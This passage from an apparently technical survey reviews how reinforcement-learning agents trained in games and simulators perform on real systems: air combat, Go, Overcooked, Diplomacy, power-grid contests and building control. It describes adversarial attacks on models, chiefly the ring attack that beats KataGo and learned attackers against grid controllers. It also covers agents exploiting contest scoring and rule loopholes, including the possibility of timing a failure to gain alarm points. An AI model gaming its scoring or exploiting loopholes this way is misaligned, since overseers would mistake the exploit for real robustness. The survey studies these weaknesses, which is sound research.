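Air combat offers a rare case in which a tactic learned in a game later had to meet real safety rules, though it does not involve allocating scarce resources. In August 2020 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest among eight teams whose programs flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, 5-0, as DARPA reported in *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

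The simulator gave the programs the other aircraft's exact position and motion at every moment, an advantage no pilot has. They did not have to aim a radar or contend with glare from the sun. The fight was also limited to guns. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), the paper on Lockheed Martin's second-place entry, an aircraft did damage while it held its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away.

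Under that rule, a shot from any direction scores, including head-on. Heron's program used head-on gun passes to great effect. American pilots are not allowed to make them in training, because two aircraft that fly at each other while aiming are likely to collide. If each flies at 400 knots, they close at about 1,350 feet per second, cross the whole scoring zone in under two seconds, and collide less than 0.4 seconds later. A program with perfect information and instant reactions can score in those two seconds, but the human pilot had been trained throughout a career not to attempt such a pass.

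The contest did not include that rule, so the program did not break it, and the tactic may be sensible in a war. But the 5-0 score combines the effects of faster reactions, better information, and freedom from a restriction that the human followed out of habit. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much of the margin would remain if the program had to find its opponent with real sensors and keep its distance.

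DARPA then put learned agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers had rebuilt so that its controls could imitate other aircraft. The first such flights took place in December 2022. DARPA reported that the agents' behaviour differed somewhat from the simulations, but without major problems. According to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and the X-62A flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023.

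In these flights, unlike in the game, the agents had to respect the safety norms that human pilots follow in practice fights, including a minimum distance between aircraft. Safety pilots in the cockpit could take control at any time, a safeguard that did not depend on the policy. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones, and only then allowed nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in little more than a second. The safety pilots did not have to step in during the dogfights.

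DARPA did not publish who won, so the flights provide little evidence of whether the agents' superiority in simulation carried over to real aircraft. They are better evidence that a team can make learned agents fly close to another aircraft within safety rules. Doing this took three years after the contest, a specially built aircraft and a crew ready to switch the agent off. A company that wants to move a policy from a simulated warehouse to a real one will rarely spend as much, and a power grid has no equivalent of testing a single aircraft in empty airspace.

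### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

When a program wins nearly every game, its owners get no warning from the results that something is wrong. By 2022 KataGo, a free Go program trained by self-play like AlphaZero, was far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained a second program solely to beat it, and described the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

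In self-play both sides keep improving, so a weakness that neither side happens to exploit can survive indefinitely. The researchers instead froze KataGo and let only the attacker learn. While planning, the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict its replies rather than assuming it would find the best move, so the attacker could look for positions in which KataGo would make mistakes. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

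The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, without playing Go well itself. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. The attacker's main method was to place a small group of stones, let KataGo build a ring around it, and then surround the ring from outside. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it, and losing so many stones decided the game. A moderately skilled human player would have seen the danger many moves earlier.

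Searching more positions gave KataGo only limited protection. When it examined ten million per move, far more than it needs to beat any professional, the attacker still won 72 per cent of the games. Without being retrained, the same attacker also beat other strong Go programs, though less often. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program with no computer help during play.

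An obvious defence is to retrain the program on its mistakes. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three versions of this idea in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, released in 2024 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2025.

| Defence | What the defenders did | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions | KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training | 91% |
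| Repeated attack and defence | The researchers trained attacker and defender in turn over nine rounds | 81% |
| A different network | They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition | 78% |

The first two defences protected against attacks already known to the defenders, but attackers trained afterwards still beat the defended programs, mostly with new variants of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be an easy place to build a robust program because the rules are exact, the task is narrow and the programs are already far better than people. As of the 2025 publication, defenders could fix a known weakness but could not build a program that withstood an opponent free to search for new ones.

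These results change what a winning record is worth. Suppose a program plays 10,000 ordinary games and never meets the kind of position it misjudges. A standard rule of thumb in statistics says that, with 95 per cent confidence, such positions arise in at most about

$$\frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

of ordinary games. That is a real assurance against ordinary opponents. It is worth nothing against someone who steers towards those positions, because the 0.03 per cent then becomes nearly 100. The guarantee from the minimax theorem would cover such an opponent, but it belongs to the minimax policy, and the attack proved that KataGo had not learned one.

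Which of these figures applies to a real system depends on whether someone is looking for its weaknesses. Weather occurs regardless of a grid policy's weaknesses, so a bad situation with a 0.03 per cent chance of arising on any given day will come up about once in nine years, and the operator can weigh that against the damage it would do. A rival bidder in an electricity market will look for weaknesses, because every mistake by the other side is worth money, and so will a customer who notices that cancelling and reordering brings a refund. The Go results are a much closer guide for those systems, but they also depended on the attackers being able to play KataGo millions of times freely and consult its network at will. A rival who sees only the prices in a daily auction would learn far more slowly, though a competitor may be able to train against a copy.

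### Self-play policies with human partners

A player in a zero-sum game benefits from an opponent's mistakes, but in a shared task a partner's mistakes hurt both players, and a program that expects perfect play from its partner may do worse than one that expects mistakes. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* and tested it in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a cramped kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both of them 20 points, so their interests are identical and any failure is one of coordination.

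The researchers trained some policies by self-play. They also recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and trained another policy with that model as its partner. The self-play policies scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but their scores dropped sharply when they played with people. In a study with 60 participants across five kitchen layouts, the policy trained with the human model generally did better than the self-play policies, though the size of the advantage varied by layout.

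Two cooks who meet in a narrow passage are in much the same position as the drivers in Chicken. Two copies of the same policy will have learned which of them steps back, but a human partner won't know this convention.

Human data is slow to collect, and for a control room there may be very little of it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that variety among training partners can partly replace it. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained self-play partners from different random starting points and saved copies of each from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new policy to cooperate with all of them. The different starting points produced partners with different conventions, and the early copies provided unskilled partners. In a study with 114 participants, the new policy scored higher with people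 than the self-play policy and the other methods it was compared with, and participants also preferred it as a partner.

The preference matters because a score may not show how the work was divided. A team may still sell plenty of soup when the program does nearly everything and the human stands aside. A dispatcher in that position would lose the practice needed to take over when something goes wrong.

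In Diplomacy, where the players compete but need each other's support, Bakhtin and colleagues did use human data. Their 2022 program learned by self-play with a penalty for straying from human habits. In simplified form, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$U(\pi) - \kappa \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Here $U$ is the expected score, and $\tau$ is a policy that imitates human players. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ departs from $\tau$. The constant $\kappa$ sets the price of departing. If $Q(a)$ is the expected score of a move $a$, the best policy chooses each move with a probability proportional to

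$$\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\kappa}$$

Suppose two moves are equally good and people choose the first nine times in ten. Nothing in ordinary self-play favours either move. The penalised policy also plays the first nine times in ten, as the other players expect. The rarer move must score about $2.2\kappa$ higher before the policy plays both equally often, so the policy follows human convention unless the difference in score is large.

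Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of their program in a Diplomacy tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every human who played more than two games, and they came first and third in a rating of all the players. This is good evidence that a program can fit in with people without performing worse. It is weaker evidence that the programs are good partners, because the tournament measured how often they won, and a Diplomacy player may win by letting an ally down at the right moment.

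More recent work varies the task instead of the partner. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues trained a policy by self-play with a single partner, using a generator that can produce billions of different Overcooked kitchens. A convention that relies on one kitchen's layout is useless in the next, so training favours general habits, such as getting out of the way. In kitchens it had not trained on, the policy achieved better results with people than competing methods did, and participants also judged it more favourably. This may be the most useful of the four results for fleets and grids, whose layouts change whenever a road closes or a line goes out for repair. The method assumes that engineers can write a generator whose variations resemble those that will occur in practice.

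### Scarcity and aggression in Gathering

Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, companies that draw on the same limited supply do not share one score. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind study, examined how learning agents behave in that situation. Two agents collected apples in a small grid world called Gathering. Each apple earned 1 point and grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam at the other one, and two hits removed the target from the game for a while. Firing earned no points and took time away from collecting.

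Each agent learned separately, treating the other as part of its environment. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly collected them and left each other alone. When apples grew back slowly, the agents learned to fire much more often, because temporarily removing the rival left all the apples to the attacker. The reward included nothing for attacking, so the aggression came from scarcity combined with the ability to remove a competitor.

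In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks attacked more. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunted a prey and earned more if both were close by at the capture. Larger networks led to more cooperation there, so greater capacity did not always make agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the harder behaviour to learn was attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack, and that extra capacity helped agents learn whichever was rewarded.

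Gathering is the closest of these experiments to allocating a scarce resource, and it suggests a check that designers can make before training starts. They can list the actions that let one participant shut another out, such as booking charging points and leaving them empty or reserving space on a power line without using it, and check whether an agent could ever increase its reward by taking them. Real markets have regulators, fines and rules against some of this conduct. Gathering had none of these, so its rate of attacks can't be used to predict behavior in a real market. It also had only two agents, which could not talk, make agreements or build a reputation.

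### What can be inferred from a game

A single clear counterexample in a game is enough to refute a general assurance. The KataGo and Overcooked cases show that a policy with a superhuman record can still make elementary blunders, and that two policies that work perfectly together may not work with people. These refutations carry over to grids and markets because the assurances were not specific to either game.

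The rates measured in these games do not carry over to other settings, because the 97 per cent, the 5-0 and the soup scores all depend on how often the game produced the relevant situation, what the players could observe and the consequences of losing. Changing any of these may change the results completely. When the organisers of the Traveller tournament altered a few rules, the best fleet went from slow and armoured to fast and unarmoured.

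The mechanism may transfer to a real system, provided that its parts are present there. For the self-sinking ship, the parts are a score that one weak unit lowers for the whole group and a way to remove that unit with little penalty. For the ring attack, they are a fixed policy and an opponent that has a motive to attack it and can try many times. An engineer can look for these parts in a real dispatch system without running a simulation. Finding them does not prove that a learner will exploit them, because it may never discover the tactic during training, or the tactic's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits.

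Successful results need more cautious interpretation than failures. The X-62A flights and the Overcooked studies both show that people can correct a bad habit, but only once they know about it. The test pilots already had a rulebook that forbade crowding another aircraft. In the Overcooked studies, researchers already suspected that human partners would be the problem and recruited some. The people in these studies were also mostly volunteers or paid participants playing short games with only points at stake. Control-room staff have years of training and written procedures, which might make them easier for a policy to predict. But they also work under pressure in rare situations that the procedures don't cover, and no Overcooked experiment has tested a policy with someone in that position.

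## Power-grid control set up as a game: the simulated competitions

Unlike the experiments in the last section, which started from games and looked for lessons about real systems, RTE's contest series, Learning to Run a Power Network, starts from a real control problem and adds turns, a score and an opponent. The contests show which behaviors are rewarded when grid control is set up this way. They cannot show how a policy would behave on real equipment, because they run entirely in simulation on synthetic grids.

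### A turn in Grid2Op

Since 2020 the contests have run on RTE's open-source simulator, Grid2Op. An episode in that year's main contest lasted one simulated week, in turns of five minutes, which makes 2,016 turns. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, a later set of test tasks built on the same simulator, list what happens in each turn:

1. A random fault or the opponent may disconnect a line.
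2. The agent acts. It can switch connections, change the output of power plants, or do nothing.
3. The simulator updates the waiting times on recently used equipment and starts any scheduled maintenance.
4. It solves the equations for alternating current to find the new load on every line. If some demand goes unmet or part of the grid has split away, the episode ends.
5. It disconnects any line that has been overloaded for more than three turns in a row.

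A line carrying more than twice its limit disconnects immediately. Before acting, an agent may test an action on a forecast of the next few turns, but the forecast does not include unexpected faults.

Most of the difficulty lies in the topology actions. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors that lines, plants and customers connect to. With everything on one busbar, the substation is a single junction. Moving some connections to the other busbar splits it into two junctions, and current across the grid takes new paths. A substation with $n$ connections can be arranged in

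$$2^{n-1}$$

ways, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing. Seven connections give 64 arrangements, and seventeen give 65,536. By default an agent may change only one substation and one line per turn, so a larger rearrangement takes several turns, during which lines may already be overheating.

### What "game over" leaves out

Ending the episode as soon as any customer loses power prevents a policy from gaining by cutting off some customers to protect the rest. But the rule also counts a village outage the same as a national blackout, so training gives the policy no incentive to choose the smaller one when an outage is unavoidable.

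Load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers, is missing from the actions as well as from the score. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the measures that real operators have and contest agents lack. The omission affected the results. Marot and colleagues examined nine test weeks that the leading agents failed to finish on one track of the 2020 contest. Four looked winnable with topology actions alone, and three seemed to need redispatch as well. The last two looked nearly impossible without further measures such as voltage control or load shedding. In those two weeks, operators of a real grid might have had to decide who would lose power, a choice the contest did not offer agents.

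The 2025 test tasks in RL2Grid still ban unmet demand, but Marchesini and colleagues write the ban as a constraint with a limit of zero. The policy therefore still can't cut a small amount of demand to prevent a larger loss. Plant owners have weaker protection, since changing their schedules only lowers the policy's score.

### The 2020 robustness track

The robustness track used a grid of 36 substations and an opponent that followed fixed rules. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes those rules. Once in every 24 hours, at a random time, the opponent cut one of ten lines and kept it out of service for four hours. It was more likely to choose a line carrying a heavy load relative to that line's own average.

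The organisers tested each agent on 24 separate weeks and put its operating cost on a fixed scale. An immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0 and completing the week scores 80. The last 20 points reward lower operating costs, and no agent earned any of them. An agent that completed 15 weeks and did no better than nothing in the other nine would therefore score

$$\frac{15 \times 80}{24} = 50$$

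A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won with 59.26, and a team from Huawei came second with 46.89. RTE's expert system, which used hand-written rules and simulation but no learning, scored about 25.

Much of that gap came from choosing good actions without learning. Huawei's team first searched for a short list of 200 useful actions and built an expert agent that simulated them and picked the best. This agent scored 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate it scored about 40, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to nearly 50. Choosing good actions added 15 to 20 points to RTE's baseline, and learning added another five to ten. Another team reached fifth place with an expert system and no reinforcement learning, scoring 41.38. On the contest's other track, which tested agents on unfamiliar mixes of renewable power, a similar system came second, with 49.32 against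 Baidu's 51.06.

On both tracks, the ten best teams' agents all simulated the most promising actions before choosing one, rather than letting a learned policy act unchecked.

Baidu's winning agent also performed unevenly. In one December week, the opponent cut a very high-voltage line at six in the morning, as demand was rising. Over the next four hours the agent made 20 changes, some in sequences of three to five that Marot and colleagues thought human operators could not work out. It then failed after another attack that they thought a human could most probably have handled. They concluded that such a program is better used as an assistant than left in charge.

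### Does a training opponent make a policy safer?

Grid operators already plan for failures under the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. Checking every possible loss at every moment takes too much computing, so Omnes and colleagues wanted agents to learn caution in advance by training against an opponent that disconnects lines.

Three leading agents from the robustness track were compared with a strong agent from an earlier 2020 contest, which had no opponent, under the conditions of both competitions.

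| Agent | Opponent in its own contest | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness winner (Baidu) | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Second place (Huawei) | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Third place | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Agent from the earlier contest | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Rule that only reconnects lines | Not trained | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The agent trained without an opponent lost two thirds of its score under attack, while Baidu's agent lost about a seventh. The agents from the robustness track also did better when there were no attacks, so their training had not made them too cautious for normal conditions.

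Omnes and colleagues admit that one agent is too few for a firm conclusion. The contests also differed in that the earlier one allowed only topology actions, while the later one added redispatch, according to van der Sar and colleagues. The later contest's agents may have coped better partly because they had more ways to respond.

In a stricter test, the researchers simulated the loss of each of the ten lines at every turn and checked whether any other line would overload before the agent could react. Baidu's agent left the grid best prepared. The second- and third-placed agents did little better than the rule that only reconnects lines, despite their much higher contest scores. Omnes and colleagues suspect that these two agents relied on repairing damage after an attack, which works only if there is time to act.

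In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker by rewarding it for lowering a grid agent's reward. Baidu's winning agent kept the grid running for all 864 turns of a three-day test without attacks, but for only about 7 turns against the learned attacker.

Part of that collapse came from more frequent attacks. Pan and colleagues allowed one every 50 turns, or nearly six a day, compared with one a day in the contest. At that rate, even an attacker that chose lines at random, favouring heavily loaded ones, cut survival to 155 turns. The further drop from 155 turns to 7 is a better measure of what the attacker gained by learning which lines to attack.

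An attacker could succeed against an agent it hadn't trained on. One attacker, trained against the winner of the earlier 2020 contest, an agent from the Korean institute KAIST, cut the survival of that contest's third-placed agent from 451 turns to 98. Keeping a control program secret would therefore give an operator limited protection. The KAIST agent performed much better than the third-placed agent without attacks but lasted only 18 turns against this attacker, so an attack can reverse the ranking of two agents.

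Pan and colleagues then retrained the KAIST agent against different attackers. The results bear directly on how a contest should choose its opponent.

| Attacker used in retraining | Turns survived without attacks | Turns survived against the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 46 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 333 |

Training against random attacks, the kind the contests use, gave no protection against an attacker that looked for weak points. Training against the learned attacker helped in both conditions, although the agent still failed well before the end of the three days. The researchers left further rounds of attack and defence for later work, so these numbers don't measure how well the retrained agent would do against a new attacker, which is the test that the hardened Go programs failed.

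The right opponent depends on the danger it represents. Random attacks are a fair substitute for storms if they occur about as often as real faults, but not for a saboteur. An agent trained against constant sabotage may learn to spend heavily on guarding against rare threats, at the expense of plant owners and customers. The contest's organisers, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), warn in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that an overly aggressive opponent can turn the contest into an unrealistic game far from operators' concerns. In the next edition, they still had the opponent attack only one power line at a time, but varied the timing and length of attacks so that agents could not learn to predict them.

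### The 2021 contest: asking the operator for help

The 2021 edition kept the opponent and also let agents send the operator an alarm when they predicted that they would fail, naming one of three areas of the grid. This made the operator a partner, whereas the policy examined in the theory section treated the operator as someone who might work against it.

An agent that could raise alarms without penalty would raise them all the time, so the organisers gave the operator an attention budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled at 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent that used all three units in a quarter of an hour could not raise another alarm for about 16 hours.

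The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the score for running the grid made up the rest. An agent that completed a week earned 100 alarm points. An agent that failed got the most credit for an alarm sent 35 minutes before the blackout, and none for an alarm sent less than 10 minutes or more than an hour ahead. An alarm that named the wrong area lost a third of the credit. Failing without a valid alarm scored −200.

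The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks and failed in the other eight. The winner gave valid warning of five of its failures, and the runner-up gave valid warning of four. Many of the missed warnings came when a sudden attack on a high-voltage line made the grid collapse too quickly for a useful alarm. Under the scoring rules, an agent that expected to fail could also raise its score by choosing when to fail. The organisers looked for agents that failed on purpose after sending an alarm and found none.

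In a separate experiment, Marot and colleagues gave the same alarm rules to an agent that did nothing and to a capable expert agent. With the better version of the rules, the passive agent sent a successful alarm in 21 of 24 scenarios and the expert agent in 13. Grid failures are easy to predict when nobody intervenes. The expert agent solves the simple problems, so the failures that remain are complicated, and it also wastes alarms on trouble that it then fixes. An operator may therefore get less reliable warnings from a better agent.

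This contest, however, represented the human operator only as a number. No person received the alarms, and the simulation continued to the blackout even after an agent sent one. The contest rewarded agents for recognising their limits, but it did not test whether a control room could take over in 35 minutes or whether an agent would accept the operator's decision.

### What the 2022 winner kept from AlphaZero

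The 2022 contest moved to a grid of 118 substations with a large share of wind and solar power. Dorfer and colleagues, from the Vienna company enliteAI, won it with an agent based on AlphaZero. In board games, AlphaZero looks ahead by building a tree of possible moves and replies. A single neural network guides the search by suggesting which moves to explore and estimating how good each position is. The network learns to suggest the moves that the search selected, so later searches start from better suggestions.

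The grid agent kept little except the tree search and a policy network, which suggests actions and learns from the search in the same way.

| Part of the method | Board games | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of experience | Self-play | 1,662 generated scenarios with random line cuts |
| Reward | Win, draw or loss at the end | A score each turn based on line loads |
| Value of a position | Estimated by a neural network | Calculated by a fixed formula |
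| Final choice | Usually the move the search visited most | The action that leads to the longest survival in the tree |
| Available moves | All legal moves | 2,000 of 72,958 topology actions |

Self-play had no obvious role, because a grid has no second player with the same moves and the opposite aim. The reward for a turn was

$$r = e^{-u - 0.5\,n}$$

where $n$ is the number of lines out of service because of overloads or the agent's own actions. While no line is overloaded, $u$ is the load on the busiest line minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. Once lines overload, $u$ adds up the same difference over all the overloaded ones. With the busiest line at 90 per cent of its limit and none switched off, the reward is 0.67. With two lines at 110 per cent it falls to 0.30.

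The agent valued a position by assuming that the current reward would continue. For a reward $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$, this gives a value of about $r/(1-\gamma)$. The forecast is crude, but grids usually change little within a few turns, and a learned estimate could not have foreseen sudden faults either. When Dorfer and colleagues tried a learned estimate, it needed more data, trained less steadily and gave worse results. They caution that more computing power could change this. They trained on 64 processor cores and one graphics card, while AlphaZero used thousands of specialised chips.

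They tested several versions on 52 new scenarios, each repeated with ten different sets of line cuts. Doing nothing kept the grid running for 19.2 per cent of the time. The policy network alone managed 50.4 per cent, while simulating all 2,000 actions and taking the best managed 61.1 per cent. The network was useful mainly for finding good candidates quickly. When it picked 25 actions and the simulator chose among them, survival rose to 65.3 per cent, and each decision took less than a quarter of the time needed to simulate all 2,000.

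The largest benefit came from combining topology actions with changes to plants' output. A controller that used only redispatch and curtailment (holding back wind or solar power) survived 74.5 per cent of the time and shifted an average of 988 megawatts per turn. The combined agent survived 82.1 per cent of the time and shifted 396 megawatts, 60 per cent less. In this case the policy reduced the burden on other firms. However, the comparison is with the researchers' own redispatch program, and a real control room might have shifted less power than that program did.

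Dorfer and colleagues name two main research problems to solve before using such an agent on a real grid. The first is how to combine topology changes with redispatch properly. They didn't have the computing power to train the topology agent alongside a redispatch program, and operators usually prefer redispatch to topology changes. The second is the number of possible actions. Cutting them from 72,958 to 2,000 made training possible but discarded most of the grid's flexibility, and a real substation may have more than two busbars. They also expect the strict safety rules for critical infrastructure to require a person or a conventional program to check each suggestion. Their demonstration system therefore gives the operator a ranked list and leaves the final choice to them.

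The contests' scoring barely penalizes topology actions, but RL2Grid reports some debate among engineers about how often switches can operate without wearing out. A policy trained on this scoring may switch more often than the equipment can withstand.

### Learned agents against simple rules

In 2022, two agents that used no learning came second and third behind the AlphaZero agent. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the runner-up combined a search through 314 topology actions with conventional optimisation. Its developers also tried reinforcement learning, but it didn't improve their result.

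Contest agents mix learning with so many hand-written rules that it's hard to tell what each contributes. RL2Grid (2025) separates the two effects by running standard algorithms with and without simple rules, over month-long episodes. On a small grid of 14 substations, PPO, a widely used algorithm, kept the grid running for 74 per cent of the month. Adding one rule, to do nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit, raised this to 99 per cent. On the grids of 36 and 118 substations, no combination of algorithm and rules in the main topology comparison survived more than 29 per cent of the month, even with only 50 actions to choose from.

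Penalising unsafe behaviour during training did not solve the problem. PPO with the multiplier method from the theory section performed poorly even on the small grid. It overloaded lines more severely than unconstrained PPO, perhaps because it never learned to run the grid well.

MARL2Grid-TR (2026) divides the grid among several agents, much as real grids have separate control zones. Marchesini and colleagues used two years of test data to measure the share of each episode that the grid survived.

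| Controller | 14 substations, topology actions | 118 substations, redispatch and curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents trained with a version of PPO | 79% | 58% |
| One agent trained with PPO | 38% | 67% |
| Several agents trained with another algorithm | 4% | 25% |
| Rule that reconnects lines | Not reported | 34% |
| Doing nothing | 18% | 29% |

The best learned agents clearly beat the simple rules in both settings, while the worst did worse than taking no action. The choice of algorithm mattered more than whether the controller used learning. The 118-substation result applies only to redispatch. When the researchers gave their best method topology actions on that grid, it failed, partly because a change that relieved one agent's zone often overloaded lines in another.

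The rule of doing nothing in safe conditions, which had helped greatly in RL2Grid, reduced survival to about 20 per cent when several agents shared control of topology on the small grid. The agents had fewer chances to practise coordinated changes. A safety rule that helps a single learner therefore may not help several.

Later work on AlphaZero again found that the search mattered more than the learned guidance. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested it on the 14-substation grid, where an agent that does nothing survives 10.5 per cent of the time. Their best version reached 98.43 per cent, compared with 91.80 per cent for the best form of PPO. A simpler version that searched without a learned policy or value estimate still reached about 90 per cent. They conclude that a reliable system needs rules based on engineering knowledge as well as reinforcement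 learning.

The best reward in the study recorded only whether the grid survived. A reward that combined several goals did much worse, at about 56 per cent, which is a problem for anyone who wants to protect more interests by adding them to the reward. A survival reward is fairly safe within the contest rules, because losing any customer ends the episode. If engineers later added load shedding to the available actions, the same reward would encourage the indiscriminate cuts described in the theory section.

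Hand-built controllers remained competitive in late 2026. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues entered that year's contest with a controller that had no learned decision rule, described in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026). It used simplified electrical calculations to propose actions, simulated the next ten minutes for each and chose the action with the cheapest safe result. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios and finished in the top five with a score of 64.39. The grid and scoring differed from those of 2020, so the score can't be compared with Baidu's 59.26.

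Part of the strategy used by Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller exploited a rule of the game. The 2026 opponent attacked each region separately. If any line on a region's target list was already out of service, the opponent cancelled its attack there and removed that attack from its schedule. The controller therefore kept one carefully chosen line in each region disconnected whenever the load allowed. This left the region with one line fewer, but the opponent could not start a new attack there.

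This mild sacrificial tactic resembles Eurisko's loopholes more than anything an engineer would do on a real grid. A storm can strike when a line is already down, so a real grid run this way would have given up spare capacity for nothing. The researchers designed the tactic themselves and stated that it depends on the contest's rule. If a learning agent found the same tactic by trial and error, there would be no such explanation, and its high score under attack would look like robustness. Organisers could expose the tactic by running the agent again with an opponent that attacks whether or not a line is already out.

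## Measured gaps between the simulator and the real system

Measuring the sim-to-real gap takes a step that RTE's contests did not include: a second run of the same policy, in the real plant or in a model more faithful than its training simulator. If $J$ is the average total reward, the gap for a policy $\pi$ is

$$G(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) defines the gap separately for each policy, since two policies from the same simulator may lose very different amounts of performance on the real system. Few researchers measure performance there. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), Wang and Hong found that only 11 per cent of the studies they reviewed on reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in a real building.

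### Voltage control in New England

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, worked with ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern US states. Despite the paper's title, they tested their agents only in simulation. The agents had to keep voltages within 5 per cent of the nominal value on a standard test grid with 14 buses (junctions where lines, plants and customers connect), a synthetic grid with 200, and the operator's own model. The researchers reduced the operator's model from about 21,000 buses to about 1,200 by merging buses separated only by circuit breakers.

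On the two smaller grids, agents trained on models with deliberately wrong line impedances (how strongly each line opposes alternating current), then controlled a grid with the correct values. Even when every line's impedance was wrong by up to 20 per cent, the agents still corrected unsafe voltages, usually in one step. The errors mainly increased the energy lost in the lines. On the New England model, an agent trained on 20 outages of one or two components then faced ten new outages. It corrected the voltages in one step in all 5,000 tests.

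Neither wrong line data nor a changed topology caused a failure, but the tests were fairly easy. The equations were correct except for errors in some of their coefficients. In some outages, losing the line fixed the voltage problem before the agent acted. Each agent also trained on the grid it later controlled, so the study doesn't measure how a policy trained on a simplified model of the New England grid performs on the detailed one.

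The study did find that an agent could overuse equipment, a problem that a voltage score does not measure. On the 200-bus grid, 17 transformers could adjust the voltage by moving mechanical switches, which wear out. One agent moved the switches on 16 or all 17 transformers in 98 per cent of 10,000 tests. After the researchers added a large enough reward for leaving equipment alone, an agent never moved the switches on more than 11.

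### From fast simulators to realistic ones

Two years later, in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, He, Gao and colleagues (2026) did move policies from simple simulators to detailed ones. One task was to control eight entrance ramps on an expressway in Changchun, China. The training simulator counted the vehicles on each stretch of road, while the detailed one followed individual vehicles as they merged and changed lanes. The other task was to control a virtual power plant, a program that runs solar panels, batteries, electric cars and heating as if they were one plant. Its training simulator treated the local grid as a single point, while the detailed one added voltage changes, line losses and network limits.

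When a learned policy controlled everything directly, moving it from the fast simulator to the realistic one cut traffic throughput by 10 per cent and raised the power plant's running costs by 12 per cent. Learned policies that only coordinated conventional controllers lost less, between 4 and 9 per cent. In the realistic simulator, the direct policy's power plant cost 11 per cent more to run than one under a conventional optimiser, and its traffic control was only half a per cent better than a conventional feedback controller's. It had been the best traffic controller in the fast simulator but was not the best in the realistic one, so choosing by fast-simulator score would have meant choosing the wrong traffic policy.

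Part of each loss occurs because the realistic task is harder, not because of anything the policy learned. He and colleagues also tested a language model that they had not trained on either task, so it couldn't have learned the fast simulator's quirks. It still lost 6 per cent on traffic and 8 per cent on the power plant. This suggests that more than half of the direct policy's loss came from the harder task, but this estimate is rough because the same language model lost less after training.

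### A heating network in a research factory

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned policy with ordinary control rules on a physical energy system in a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The system has a gas boiler, a heat store and two units that burn gas to produce heat and electricity.

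| Average result | Rules, simulated | Learned policy, simulated | Rules, real | Learned policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
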